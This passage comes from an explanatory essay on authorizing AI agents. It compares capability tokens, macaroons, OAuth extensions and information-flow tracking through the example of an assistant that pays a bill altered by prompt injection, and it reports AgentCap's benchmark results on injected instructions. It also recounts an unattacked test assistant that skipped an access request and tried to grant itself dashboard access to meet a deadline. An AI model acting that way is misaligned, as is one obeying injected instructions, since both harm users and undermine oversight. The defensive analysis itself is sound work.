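    forwarder.pay(amount):
        refuse unless on, not used, amount ≤ £100, time < 10:10
        used = true
        pay_electricity(amount)

    switch.off():
        on = false

    return forwarder, switch
```

The assistant gets the forwarder, and Alice's banking app keeps the switch. If Alice changes her mind at 10:04, the app calls switch.off(), and the assistant's next attempt to pay fails. Any attempt by a sub-agent that received the forwarder from the assistant also fails, because neither of them had a direct reference to pay_electricity. The assistant can instead give the sub-agent a second forwarder that passes calls to the first, so that the assistant can cut off the sub-agent without losing its own access.

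The weakness is that Alice has to set up the forwarder in advance. If she gives the assistant the direct reference, she can't put a forwarder in front of it later. Each forwarder also adds a step to every call, although the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS avoid most of this extra work by caching where a chain of forwarders ends.

An issuer can withdraw tokens in other ways, which differ mainly in how long a withdrawn right keeps working and how much the issuer has to track.

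| Method | When the right stops working | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarder on one machine | At the next call | An extra step per call, which the system can often skip |
| Forwarder on a network | At the next request | An extra network trip per request, through a server that must stay up |
| Expiry time | At the deadline | A clock check |
| Issuer deletes or blocks the identifier | At the next request | A lookup in records that all the issuer's servers share |
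| Short-lived discharge from another service | When the last discharge expires | Fetching a new discharge every few seconds or minutes |

Expiry takes the least work because nobody has to send a message, but Alice would have to wait until 10:10, and ten minutes is more than enough for a misled assistant to make a payment. If a payment may happen only once, the bank has to record the token's identifier anyway, so blocking it early takes almost no extra work. Expiry still ends any tokens that everyone has forgotten about.

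Repeated discharges suit rights that an agent uses many times. In Birgisson and colleagues' test application, supplying the discharges from a separate browser window added about three milliseconds per image.

Stripe combines several of these methods. According to Stripe's *shared payment tokens*, the agent can revoke a token at any time, and Stripe then notifies both the agent and the seller. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists four reasons a token can stop working: it reached its spending limit, it expired, the seller resolved it, or the issuer revoked it. None of these methods recovers money that has already left the account.

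### Stolen tokens

Macaroons, web cookies and many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Copies can leak through a log file, a forwarded link, a fake website or an agent's own output.

The damage from a stolen token depends on what the token permits. A thief with Alice's bill macaroon can only pay her electricity company, though that would use up the one permitted payment. A thief with a token for any payment from her account could empty it. Narrow limits help less with reading, since a thief who can read a single confidential email already has the information he wanted.

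Caveats can make a stolen copy harder to use. The bank could accept the macaroon only from a particular network address, or only over a connection that uses a particular cryptographic key. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires a message signed with a certain private key. The assistant keeps that key and sends a signed message with every request, so a thief who copies only the macaroon can't use it. Each signature has to cover something new, or the thief could copy that as well. Madden (2024) shows in a set of slides how macaroons can carry standard OAuth fields as caveats, including the one for confirming a key. He lists the lack of any standard for macaroons among his reasons not to use them.

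Binding a token to a key makes the token harder to pass on, because the recipient needs its own key and somebody has to name that key in the token. Binding does not protect against prompt injection, since a misled assistant will sign the bad request with the correct key.

### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that issues a new token for almost every action. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool call goes through these steps:

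1. The model proposes a call and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay_bill".
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request against rules that the developer wrote. If every check passes, it issues a signed token.
3. A gateway between the agent and the tool server checks the token's signature, expiry, remaining calls and revocation status. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the action and resource match.
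4. The gateway forwards the call and returns the result.

Each token names an agent, a session, an action, a resource and an intent. It also records when it was issued, when it expires, how many calls it allows, and the agent's trust score at the time of issue. The remaining fields contain prerequisites, forbidden combinations with other capabilities, and a reference to the audit log. The model supplies the intent, so a misled model can declare a false one. The declaration only limits the call to purposes the developer has approved for that tool.

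The paper gives a rule for sending money that is close to Alice's case. It allows one call within 30 seconds, and only after the agent has checked the balance. But the resource is "bank_account/transfers", which covers every transfer, and the token has no field for a payee or an amount. The "budget" in AgentCap limits the number of calls, not the amount of money. The policy engine separately checks whether the payee came from a trusted source. The printed rule requires no such check on the amount, so the £98 bill would pass, and a £9,800 bill apparently would too.

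An agent can also lose permissions because of what it does. Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused request, or a completed call that the surrounding system marks as abnormal, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three such events in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second. After the third, the system revokes everything the agent holds and isolates it.

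Recovery is slow, because a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1. The rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. By these figures, a single refusal would stop an agent from getting a new payment token until it had completed 79 normal actions. That may be sensible after an attack but would be very annoying after an honest mistake. An attacker could also disable the assistant by injecting instructions that cause three refusals. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings, and the one legitimate request in each trial always went through, but this is little evidence about long sessions with occasional errors.

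The main evaluation of AgentCap ran each model with and without it on two collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and the evaluation added 51 clean ones.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
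|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant to produce a misleading answer rather than a tool call. The others used a value that the policy didn't check or that came from an unlabelled field.

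Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, an earlier defence in which the model writes the policy at runtime, on AgentDojo. Progent let more attacks through than AgentCap. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack, compared with AgentCap's 78.35%, and 59.64% under attack, compared with 74.88%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent because the researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the tools and the benchmark's task descriptions. They froze the policies before the evaluation and included no rules for particular attacks, but a developer whose users can ask for anything won't have a list of tasks in advance.

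Each result comes from a single run, and the attacks came from the benchmarks and weren't designed to get around AgentCap. The large drop in attack success is still hard to attribute to chance. It's less clear how much of the drop comes from the capabilities, because the checks weren't switched off one at a time in the benchmark runs. One small scenario suggests that the token's limits did little by themselves. A version with only expiry times and call limits let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls and completed the task.

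Issuing and verifying tokens adds very little delay. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, verifying one took 80, and verifying a chain with three levels of delegation took 151.

### Where AgentCap leaves the classical model

In the object-capability model, any program that has a reference can use it. AgentCap's gateway also checks which agent is presenting the token. An agent can pass authority to another only within the same session, and only if the developer's rules allow its type of agent to delegate to the other's type. The gateway then follows the chain of signatures back to the original token. An agent outside the chain can't use a copy, so AgentCap protects against theft much better than a plain bearer token does.

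However, its delegation is less flexible than a macaroon's. An agent can pass on a token that allows fewer calls, less time and fewer further handovers, but it can't change the action or resource. For example, an assistant with a token for all transfers can't pass on one that only allows transfers to the electricity company.

Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons "credentials, not capabilities", because having one is necessary for access but may not be enough. AgentCap's tokens fit that description too. They also depart further from Hardy's solution, in which the compiler received a reference to each file and could name nothing else. In AgentCap, the model can name any account, and the software around it then requests a matching token from the policy engine. The payment depends on how the engine evaluates the agent and the request, and the token mainly carries the result to the gateway.

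## The case for identity-based access control

AgentCap's gateway checks which agent is presenting a token, so even a system built around capabilities relies partly on identity. Many designers would base access control mainly on identity. They point out that an owner can list everyone who may reach a resource, an administrator can remove a person from every system at once, and a log can record who took each action. Organizations also already run the software that does this.

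### Listing people and removing them

Alice's bank keeps a list of who may pay from her account, so she can check by reading two names. If the assistant held a macaroon instead, the bank would know it had issued one but not who else had a copy, because holders can pass copies on without contacting the bank. An auditor at a company with thousands of shared files needs to know who has access to each one.

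Defenders of capabilities reply that the list shows only direct access, so it leaves out the stranger who can steer the assistant by email. Tracing references, as Miller and Shapiro propose, gives an upper limit on everything a program could ever reach, which is closer to what the auditor needs. This is a good reply for programs on one machine, where a reviewer can see all the references, but much weaker for tokens on a network, where usually nobody can see every copy.

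Now suppose Alice also uses the assistant to pay invoices at work, and then leaves her job. An administrator disables her account with the company's identity provider, the service that handles logins for its systems, and each system that consults the provider denies her access. Nobody has to remember what she had access to. If the company had given her capabilities, it would have to find them all, unless it had put a forwarder it could switch off in front of each one. A company could set up these forwarders, but it already disables accounts when people leave.

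Removal by identity can leave some access in place too. A token issued before Alice left may work until it expires, and an agent that runs on a shared password keeps working after she has gone. Removal can also stop more than intended. If Alice only wants to stop the electricity payment, disabling the assistant stops everything else it is doing for her.

Agents' access needs attention more often than employees' access does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists reasons to withdraw an agent's access, including a finished task, a removed tool, a change of model and a poisoned memory. It recommends retiring an agent's identity rather than deleting it, to preserve its records.

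### Acting as Alice and acting for Alice

An assistant that logs in with Alice's password is impersonating her. The bank records "Alice paid £84.20", as it would if she had paid herself. Under delegation, the assistant has its own identity, and the bank records "Alice's assistant paid £84.20 for Alice". The bank can then give Alice and her assistant different permissions, for example by letting Alice add a new payee but refusing the assistant.

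Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that work for anyone who has them. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo object to both shared keys and borrowed passwords. They argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. They consider this harder for consumer services because a bank, for example, has little control over the software its customers use and may struggle to tell an agent from a person if both log in with the same password.

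In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, gives an example of how a separate identity helps control an AI agent. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had attacked it. In the design Vuppala recommends, the application recognizes the caller as the assistant and refuses. If the assistant had borrowed an administrator's account, the grant would have succeeded, and the log would have shown an ordinary change by an administrator.

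Capability systems can also keep a log like this. The issuer can give each agent a different token and record who received it, and AIP's signed blocks already name every agent in the chain. With a plain bearer token, though, the log shows which token someone used but not who used it.

Even a complete log may not show why an agent acted. If the attacker gets his account number into the bill, the entry will read "Alice's assistant paid the attacker for Alice". An investigator can use this accurate entry to identify the agent, but it doesn't include the email that caused the payment. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something, which is easy to get, from proof that a person intended the result, which they call an open problem.

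"Alice's assistant" is also less definite than a person's name. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority a person has delegated. The same configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. Even when a bank knows exactly which process is calling, it can be unable to predict what that process will do next.

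### Token Exchange

OAuth's Token Exchange, which was slower than macaroons in the tests by Veski and colleagues, can record both Alice and her assistant in one token. The assistant asks an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, to exchange what it has for a token that the bank will accept. A simplified request for the electricity bill would carry these fields:

```
grant_type:     token-exchange
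subject_token:  (a token that identifies Alice)
actor_token:    (a token that identifies her assistant)
audience:       bank-payments
scope:          payments.create
```

The server checks both tokens and, if its policy allows, returns a new one containing:

```
sub:    alice
act:    { sub: alice-assistant }
aud:    bank-payments
scope:  payments.create
exp:    10:10
```

The "sub" field names the person whose authority the token carries, and "act" names the party using it. The standard also permits impersonation, where the token names only Alice. If the assistant passes the job to a payer sub-agent, the server can issue another token with the payer in "act" and the assistant nested inside it. Under the standard, recipients must ignore the nested names when they decide on access. The chain of names helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't supply the information Close said was missing.

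When a token names both a user and an agent service, the system must decide whose rights apply. *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, allows only actions that are permitted to both the user and the agent service and needed for the task. This is safe, but like a strict check on the chain of callers, it would stop Hardy's compiler from writing its own statistics. An assistant that keeps a log Alice can't edit would have to write to it under its own identity alone, and some code would have to choose the right identity each time.

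The bigger problem for Alice is the token's scope. "payments.create" covers every payment from her account, so the bank would accept the token for a payment to the attacker's account or a payment of £98. A server can define narrower scopes, but a scope is a short label, and it would be impractical to define one for every bill.

### Rich Authorization Requests

Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the label with a structured description of what the agent wants to do. For the electricity bill, it could look like this:

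```
authorization_details: [{
    type:              payment_initiation
    actions:           [initiate]
    locations:         [the bank's payment service]
    creditorName:      Electricity company
    creditorAccount:   (the company's account number)
    instructedAmount:  { currency: GBP, amount: 84.20 }
}]
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the server should expect. "actions" and "locations" are common fields that any type can use, while the payee and amount belong to this type of payment. The process would go as follows:

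1. The assistant reads the bill and sends the request to the authorization server.
2. The server shows Alice the payee and the amount, and she approves them.
3. The server issues a token that contains the approved details.
4. The assistant presents the token with its payment request. The bank compares the two and refuses if the account or amount differs.

If an injected instruction makes the assistant attempt a different payment after step 2, the bank refuses it. If the bill was already false at step 1, the request contains the attacker's account or the £98, and Alice has to notice, though she might not know what her bill should be. NIST also warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading, and attackers already exploit this habit by sending one login prompt after another.

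With the £100 capability from earlier, a false bill couldn't change the payee, but Alice had to guess the amount. The bank could combine the two methods by taking the payee from her saved list and asking her to approve only the amount.

A token like this is close to a capability, since it covers only one action on one resource and nobody can forge it. One difference is that the payment request repeats the payee and amount, so the assistant still names the account separately from the token that authorizes the payment. The bank could remove that difference by taking both values only from the token. Similarly, in Vuppala's design, the service that grants access to the dashboard reads the approved details from a stored record rather than from the agent.

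The other difference is that an agent normally has to go back to the server to pass on an OAuth token, but not to pass on a macaroon. The bank can also restrict the token to the assistant with DPoP, a standard that binds a token to a key the sender must prove it holds. Silverlock points out that a DPoP signature covers the request's web address and type but not its contents. A typical payment request has the payee and amount in its contents, so the signature alone wouldn't stop anyone from changing them.

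Neither extension determines how much Alice may delegate. Her bank has to decide that, and it needs rules for doing so.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Large organizations usually base access rules on people's roles, on attributes of the person, resource and situation, or on relationships such as ownership, and seldom list individuals. A good rule for an agent should be able to specify which agent is acting, for whom and for what task.

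| Basis of the rule | A rule for Alice's bill | This agent? | For Alice? | For this task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Any agent with the role "bill payer" may make payments | Only as one of a group | No | Only with a new role for each task |
| Attributes | Allow if the agent is Alice's assistant, the user is Alice, the payee is on her saved list and the amount is at most £100 | Yes | Yes | Only if a reliable source supplies the task |
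| Relationships | Allow if the agent acts for the account's owner and the owner is a customer of the payee | Yes | Yes | No |

Roles are easy to manage but too coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant", whose access should depend on the customer and the ticket it is working on. Relationship rules suit shared documents and accounts, where ownership matters most, but they can't show whether a series of steps still serves the purpose somebody approved.

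Attribute rules are the most expressive of the three. The one in the table stops the payment to the attacker, though not the £98. Attribute rules also avoid Close's argument, because they can use more information about the request. But someone has to supply that information, and if the model itself supplies the purpose of a payment, the rule depends on the program it is supposed to control. AgentCap's declared intents had the same problem. Silverlock's solution is to have a person define a template for each kind of task beforehand, which the system fills in when it starts the agent, so the agent never declares its own task. This should work well for monthly bills and less well for an assistant that people can ask for anything.

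A defender of capabilities would object that the permission in an attribute rule is still ambient. Suppose the assistant is processing an invoice for Alice's employer and mistakenly pays her electricity company from her own account. The bank allows the payment because the payee is on her list and the amount is under £100. The assistant never had to select its authority to pay household bills. A rule that includes the task could catch this mistake, but something would then have to connect each payment to the right task, and a capability issued for that task would do so.

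### Where the standards stand

Identity-based control is appealing largely because organizations don't have to start again. NIST recommends building on OAuth and on SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a short-lived identity. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project along these lines in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The proposal was open for comment until 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*.

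*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October after more than 600 responses arrived, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat every agent as an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Each agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a log that the agent can't alter. NIST expects that stopping a confused deputy will take several of these measures together. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. A practical guide with example systems is still to come.

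The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is further along, because developers can already use its rules. Surapani and colleagues report that MCP has treated tool servers as OAuth services since March 2025. The 28 July 2026 revision requires a client to name the server a token is for, so a calendar server can't take a token it receives and use it at the bank. It also lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call. But these rules cover only the connection between an agent's software and a tool server. They don't carry Alice's identity through a chain of agents, and Silverlock notes that they don't specify which tools or values a token permits.

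At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, the position on 16 August 2026 was mixed:

| Document | What it would contribute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | Names for both user and agent; a detailed description of the action | Published standards |
| OAuth 2.1 | The updated version of OAuth that MCP builds on | Draft, with submission for approval planned for December |
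| WIMSE | Identity for running programs as they call one another | Working-group drafts |
| AIMS | One scheme for agents' identity, delegation and audit | Individual proposal that no working group had adopted |

AIMS has the broadest scope, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its security sections were unfinished. They also concluded that OAuth handles a single handover well but does not fully handle longer chains.

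Supporters of capabilities can reply that familiar systems are an advantage only if they can do the job. An OAuth server can issue very narrow tokens, so a company could keep its existing software and still move towards capabilities. SpruceID, a digital identity company, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with capability-style credentials for security, scalability and running costs. Such a test would be useful because most of this debate rests on designs and documentation.

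### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents. Applied to Alice's assistant, they are:

1. **Attributability.** The bank can trace a payment through every agent back to Alice, and doesn't just see the last credential.
2. **Explicit delegation.** A record specifies the permitted action, resource, recipient, time, purpose and number of handovers.
3. **Monotonic attenuation.** No agent passes on more authority than it received.
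4. **Aggregation bounds.** The task limits what the assistant may work out by combining sources. An agent with Alice's calendar, location and email could infer a relationship that none of them reveals separately.
5. **Temporal validity.** Authority ends when the task ends or changes, even if the token hasn't expired.
6. **Runtime enforcement.** A control outside the model checks each tool call and can refuse it.
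7. **Tamper-resistant audit.** Alice can later find out what the assistant did and on whose authority, from records that the assistant can't change.

They don't claim the list is complete. They score three arrangements against it: a single organization's MCP servers with OAuth 2.1; Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial cloud service; and a hypothetical workflow in which an agent at one organization gives work to an agent at another.

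| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Monotonic attenuation | None | None | None |
| Aggregation bounds | None | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | Substantial | Substantial | None |
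| Tamper-resistant audit | Partial | Substantial | None |

The scores come from specifications and official documentation, not from tests of working systems. The column of "None" for two organizations is weak evidence about any real product, but it reflects a genuine difficulty, since the two share no identity provider, rules or logs. Even Bedrock, which scores "substantial" for attributability, traces every call to the agent's own account without identifying the person the agent was working for.

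Both of the real arrangements fail on attenuation. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its account's permissions and doesn't pass on a narrower share of what the user delegated. In a separate comparison of mechanisms, Surapani and colleagues rate only capabilities "complete" on attenuation. OAuth scores "none" on attenuation but "substantial" on temporal validity, where capabilities score "none".

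That last rating looks wrong, because the capability category includes macaroons and the same review describes adding a time limit to one. Capabilities' rating of "none" for attributability is easier to defend, because a bare reference doesn't identify its user. Two of the authors assigned the ratings independently and initially disagreed on nine of the seventy.

The review also rates how well practice supports each mechanism, and identity-based mechanisms have a clear lead. Organizations use OAuth, role-based rules and attribute-based rules in production. They also use macaroons in production, but Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces object-capability rules all the way from the user to the tool.

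## The case that authority must follow influence

Even a framework that enforced object-capability rules end to end would let Alice's assistant pay the inflated £98 bill, because the attacker can change the amount without a capability.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, proved that capabilities in general, not just one design, cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. They defined a very small programming language and what it means for a program in it to be free of these attacks, then found programs that stay open to attack even when a capability system enforces its rules perfectly. Their remedy is to record whose data influenced each value and check that record before every protected write.

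### A language of reads and writes

Programs in this language do little more than read and write memory locations, choose between branches and repeat steps. Every location has an owner. The owners, called principals, are ordered by how much authority they have. Code runs in regions, and each region has the authority of one principal. If O(r) is the owner of location r, the whole security policy is one rule:

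```
code in region ρ may write to r only if ρ ≥ O(r)
```

Anyone may read anything they have a reference to, so the results are about wrong payments and overwritten files, not leaked emails.

Rajani and colleagues enforce the rule in two ways. The access-control version checks the rule whenever code writes to a location. The capability version checks every value the code computes and stops the program if the value is a write reference that the region has no right to use, so code can never hold a reference it couldn't use. This is how they express Property A, no designation without authority.

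Suppose a program acting as a courier may write to location r1 but not to r2, and it tries to store a reference to r2 in r1 for someone else to collect. Access control allows this because the program writes only to r1. The capability version stops the program for even computing a reference to r2. Access control allows everything the capability version allows, as well as programs like this one. This result formally proves what Miller, Yee and Shapiro had argued informally against the Equivalence Myth. Both versions enforce the policy that no region changes a location it has no right to write to.

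In most capability systems, a program can pass a reference to any program it can reach, and the system doesn't check the recipient against a policy. Rajani and colleagues rejected that approach because a bug that leaked a reference would then count as a legitimate grant. Their version is closer to Firefox's "security membrane", which restricts the objects that pass from one web domain to another. They admit that checking every value adds a lot of overhead. The extra checks only make it harder for an attacker to get a reference, so an attack that works despite them should also work on an ordinary capability system.

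### What counts as an attack

To test a program, Rajani and colleagues leave a gap in it for the attacker's code, which runs with the attacker's authority. They also fix a set of locations that he wants to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, whatever code he puts in the gap, at least one of these conditions holds for each of those locations when the program finishes:

1. The location would have ended up with the same value whatever code he had used.
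2. He could have written that value there himself, without the deputy.

If the first condition holds, he had no control over the result, and if the second holds, he didn't need a deputy. The definition depends only on what ends up in memory, not on who named which file or who held which reference.

### Four programs

In each program below, the attacker's code runs first with the lowest authority, and the deputy's code runs next with the highest. `read(x)` stands for the contents of location x.

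The first is Hardy's compiler, without its record-keeping:

```
deputy { read(output) := compile(read(source)) }
```

The customer stores his program in `source` and a reference to a file in `output`. Under access control, an attacker can store a reference to a protected file, and the compiler will overwrite that file. Under capabilities, he has to compute the reference before he can store it, and the system prevents him from computing a reference to a protected file. He can supply references only to files he could already write to, so condition 2 holds. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation.

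In a value attack, the deputy chooses the location and the attacker chooses what goes into it:

```
deputy { protected := read(form) }
```

The attacker may write to `form` but not to `protected`. If he writes 42 to `form`, `protected` ends up containing 42, and if he writes 41, it ends up containing 41. Both conditions fail. The capability system doesn't prevent this, because the deputy uses its own reference to `protected` and the attacker supplies only a number. Rajani and colleagues give SQL injection as an example, with the web server as the deputy.

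The attacker doesn't even have to supply the number:

```
deputy { if read(flag) then protected := 41 else protected := 42 }
```

Here he sets `flag` to true or false. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but he has implicit influence because he decides which one the deputy writes.

The last program depends on what was in memory (the "heap") at the start:

```
deputy { read(slot) := read(form) }
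```

The attacker can write to both `slot` and `form`. Suppose `slot` already contains a reference to a protected location. The attacker leaves it there and puts 42 in `form`, and the deputy then writes 42 to the protected location. The attacker never held the reference or passed it to anyone.

Changing the account on Alice's bill, change (a), corresponds to the compiler example because the attacker picks where the money goes. This holds only if each company Alice pays has its own payment capability. If the payment tool takes an account number as text, the account is just another value, and changing it is a value attack, as is changing the amount, change (b). An email marked "final notice" would be implicit influence if it persuaded the assistant to pay a genuine bill that Alice meant to dispute, even though the account and amount would both be correct.

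### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the initial memory nor the deputy's own code contains a write reference to a location that the attacker wants to change but can't himself write to. The deputy could then get such a reference only from the attacker, and the capability system prevents the attacker from supplying one.

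In other words, the deputy is safe if it has no power the attacker would want to use. Rajani and colleagues say these restrictions make the language useless for almost any practical purpose. Alice's assistant would satisfy them only if it had no capability to pay from her account, and then it couldn't pay her bills.

### Tracking what influenced a value

The alternative adds a label for every value to ordinary access control. A value written directly into the code gets the highest label. When code reads a location, the label drops to the highest level that is no higher than either the previous label or the location's owner. Before the deputy writes to a location, the system checks that the value's label and the reference's label are both at least as high as the location's owner.

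For Alice's bill, suppose that a stranger ranks below Alice, that strangers can write to her inbox, and that she owns the payment instruction:

```
£98 read from the email    label: stranger
payment instruction        owner: Alice
required                   stranger ≥ Alice
result                     false, so the system refuses the write
```

Rajani and colleagues call this explicit-only tracking, because it follows values as code reads and copies them, but it ignores branches. It stops the value attack. It also stops the initial-heap attack, because the reference came from a location the attacker could write to and so has a low label. It misses implicit influence, since 41 and 42 both have the highest label.

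Full tracking adds a label for the point the program has reached. When the program enters a branch, the label drops to reflect whatever the branch condition depended on, and it rises again when the program leaves. Every protected write must also pass a check on this label. In the third program, the deputy reaches either write only by reading the attacker's flag, so the system refuses both.

| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit-only tracking | Full tracking |
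|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit designation | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Value attack | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Implicit influence | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| Initial heap | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

To guarantee freedom from confused-deputy attacks, explicit-only tracking still requires that the deputy's code contain no protected reference the attacker wants, but it allows such references in memory locations the attacker can write to, though not in protected ones. Full tracking needs no restrictions on code or memory. Its proof relies on a stronger property called non-interference, which means roughly that low-authority data never affects high-authority data. Every program with that property is free of confused-deputy attacks, but a program can be free of them without it. For example, a deputy might violate non-interference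 by copying low-authority data into a protected location, yet no attack is possible if the attacker never runs any code.

### Safe programs that each method stops

Capabilities and explicit-only tracking can't be ranked by strictness, because neither allows everything the other does. Two harmless programs, Examples 6 and 8 in Rajani and colleagues' paper, show this. A designer therefore can't choose between the two methods simply by deciding how cautious to be.

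In Example 6, the attacker's code runs, and then the deputy writes the number 1 to a protected location. The attacker can't change the location or the number. But if his code computes a reference it has no right to use, the capability version stops the whole program before the deputy runs, whereas explicit-only tracking lets the program finish.

In Example 8, one region copies a value from one location to another. The region has the right to write to both, and there is no attacker's code. Capabilities allow the copy, but explicit-only tracking refuses it because the first location's owner ranks below the second's, which makes the value's label too low.

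Example 6 is partly a product of the model. In an ordinary capability system, the attacker couldn't form the forbidden reference, so there would be nothing to stop. Rajani and colleagues' summary also excludes the example from the programs for which either method guarantees safety, because the deputy's code contains a protected reference. An easy fix is to have the deputy write to a location the attacker doesn't care about.

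Example 8 matters more for agents because it describes most of their useful work. An assistant that copies £84.20 from a genuine bill into a payment moves a value from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. A label shows where a number came from but not whether it is correct, so a tracking system blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or inflated. Full tracking blocks even more, including another harmless program in which a region uses low-authority data only to choose between two fixed numbers. Explicit-only tracking allows that program.

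### Endorsement

Hardy's compiler already needed an exception. In the version that Rajani and colleagues use, the compiler charges customers and records each charge in the billing file. The charge depends on the program the customer submits, so the customer influences a file he has no right to write to. The compiler's owner wants this to happen, but the two conditions above count it as an attack. So does the four-part definition from *Proof-of-Continuity*, since the customer lacks the right to write to the file and his request leads the compiler to use that right.

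Rajani and colleagues deal with this by letting a programmer mark a region as endorsed, which declares that the deputy is acting on somebody else's data deliberately. The tracking systems skip the label check inside an endorsed region, and the definition of an attack applies only to the stretches of program between such regions. The compiler then has two parts:

```
ordinary   { read(output) := compile(read(source)) }
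endorsed   { billing_file := charge_for(read(source)) }
```

The customer can affect the billing file through `charge_for`, which should produce only legitimate charges. He can't make the compiler overwrite the file with its output, because the line that writes the output is in the ordinary region.

Endorsement turns off a check without replacing it. If the programmer replaced `charge_for(read(source))` with a plain copy of whatever the customer typed, the program would still satisfy the definition. The guarantee for full tracking, which Rajani and colleagues describe as unconditional, therefore covers everything except the step where someone accepts outside influence, and handling Alice's bill consists entirely of that step. Her bank might compare the amount with last winter's bills, ask Alice to confirm it, or accept any number below £100. The proof gives no reason to choose one of these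 over the others.

### The reply from capability researchers

In *Confused deputy* (July 2026), Karp asked other capability researchers whether anyone had proved that confused deputies can't occur in a capability system. William Leslie answered that they can occur. A deputy could keep its capabilities in a table and use whichever one the client names. But if the deputy uses a capability that the client provides, the client must already have had the right to use it. A programmer can therefore build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but a capability system doesn't guarantee that every deputy will be built that way.

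Miller agreed that a deputy is safe if it designates things only by capabilities. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't meet, although he thinks most of them are safe anyway. His own, looser rule of thumb is that a deputy that doesn't amplify rights is probably not vulnerable. He suggested two doctoral theses for formal proofs, and Karp found what he was looking for in Fred Spiessens's *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, which Miller had also cited in the 2009 argument about ACLs.

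Rights amplification means combining two things to get authority that neither gives alone. The usual example is a sealed box containing a capability, which anyone can carry but only someone with the matching unsealer can open. A person can use the box to point at something without having any right to it, so the box brings back the separation between pointing at a thing and having authority over it that Property A removes.

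In the mailing-list thread where Miller described Ethereum's access check, a participant named Lemmer Webber showed how this can go wrong. In the example, a bot rewrites blog posts in capital letters as a joke. A blogger who enjoys it gives the bot an unsealer for all her posts, including the private ones. Anyone can point the bot at a post, and it publishes its version as a comment and sends a copy to whoever asked. Someone without access to the private posts can therefore point the bot at one and receive the text in his inbox. Lemmer Webber's more extreme case was a program that keeps all its unsealers together and tries each until one opens the sealed box.

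Kevin Reid replied that a program can use sealed boxes safely if it keeps track of what each unsealer is for and uses it only for that purpose. For the bot, he suggested a separate instance for each person who grants it access, so that a stranger couldn't use the blogger's instance. Miller said he couldn't recall rights amplification causing an accidental confused deputy in an object-capability system, but added that nobody had looked very hard.

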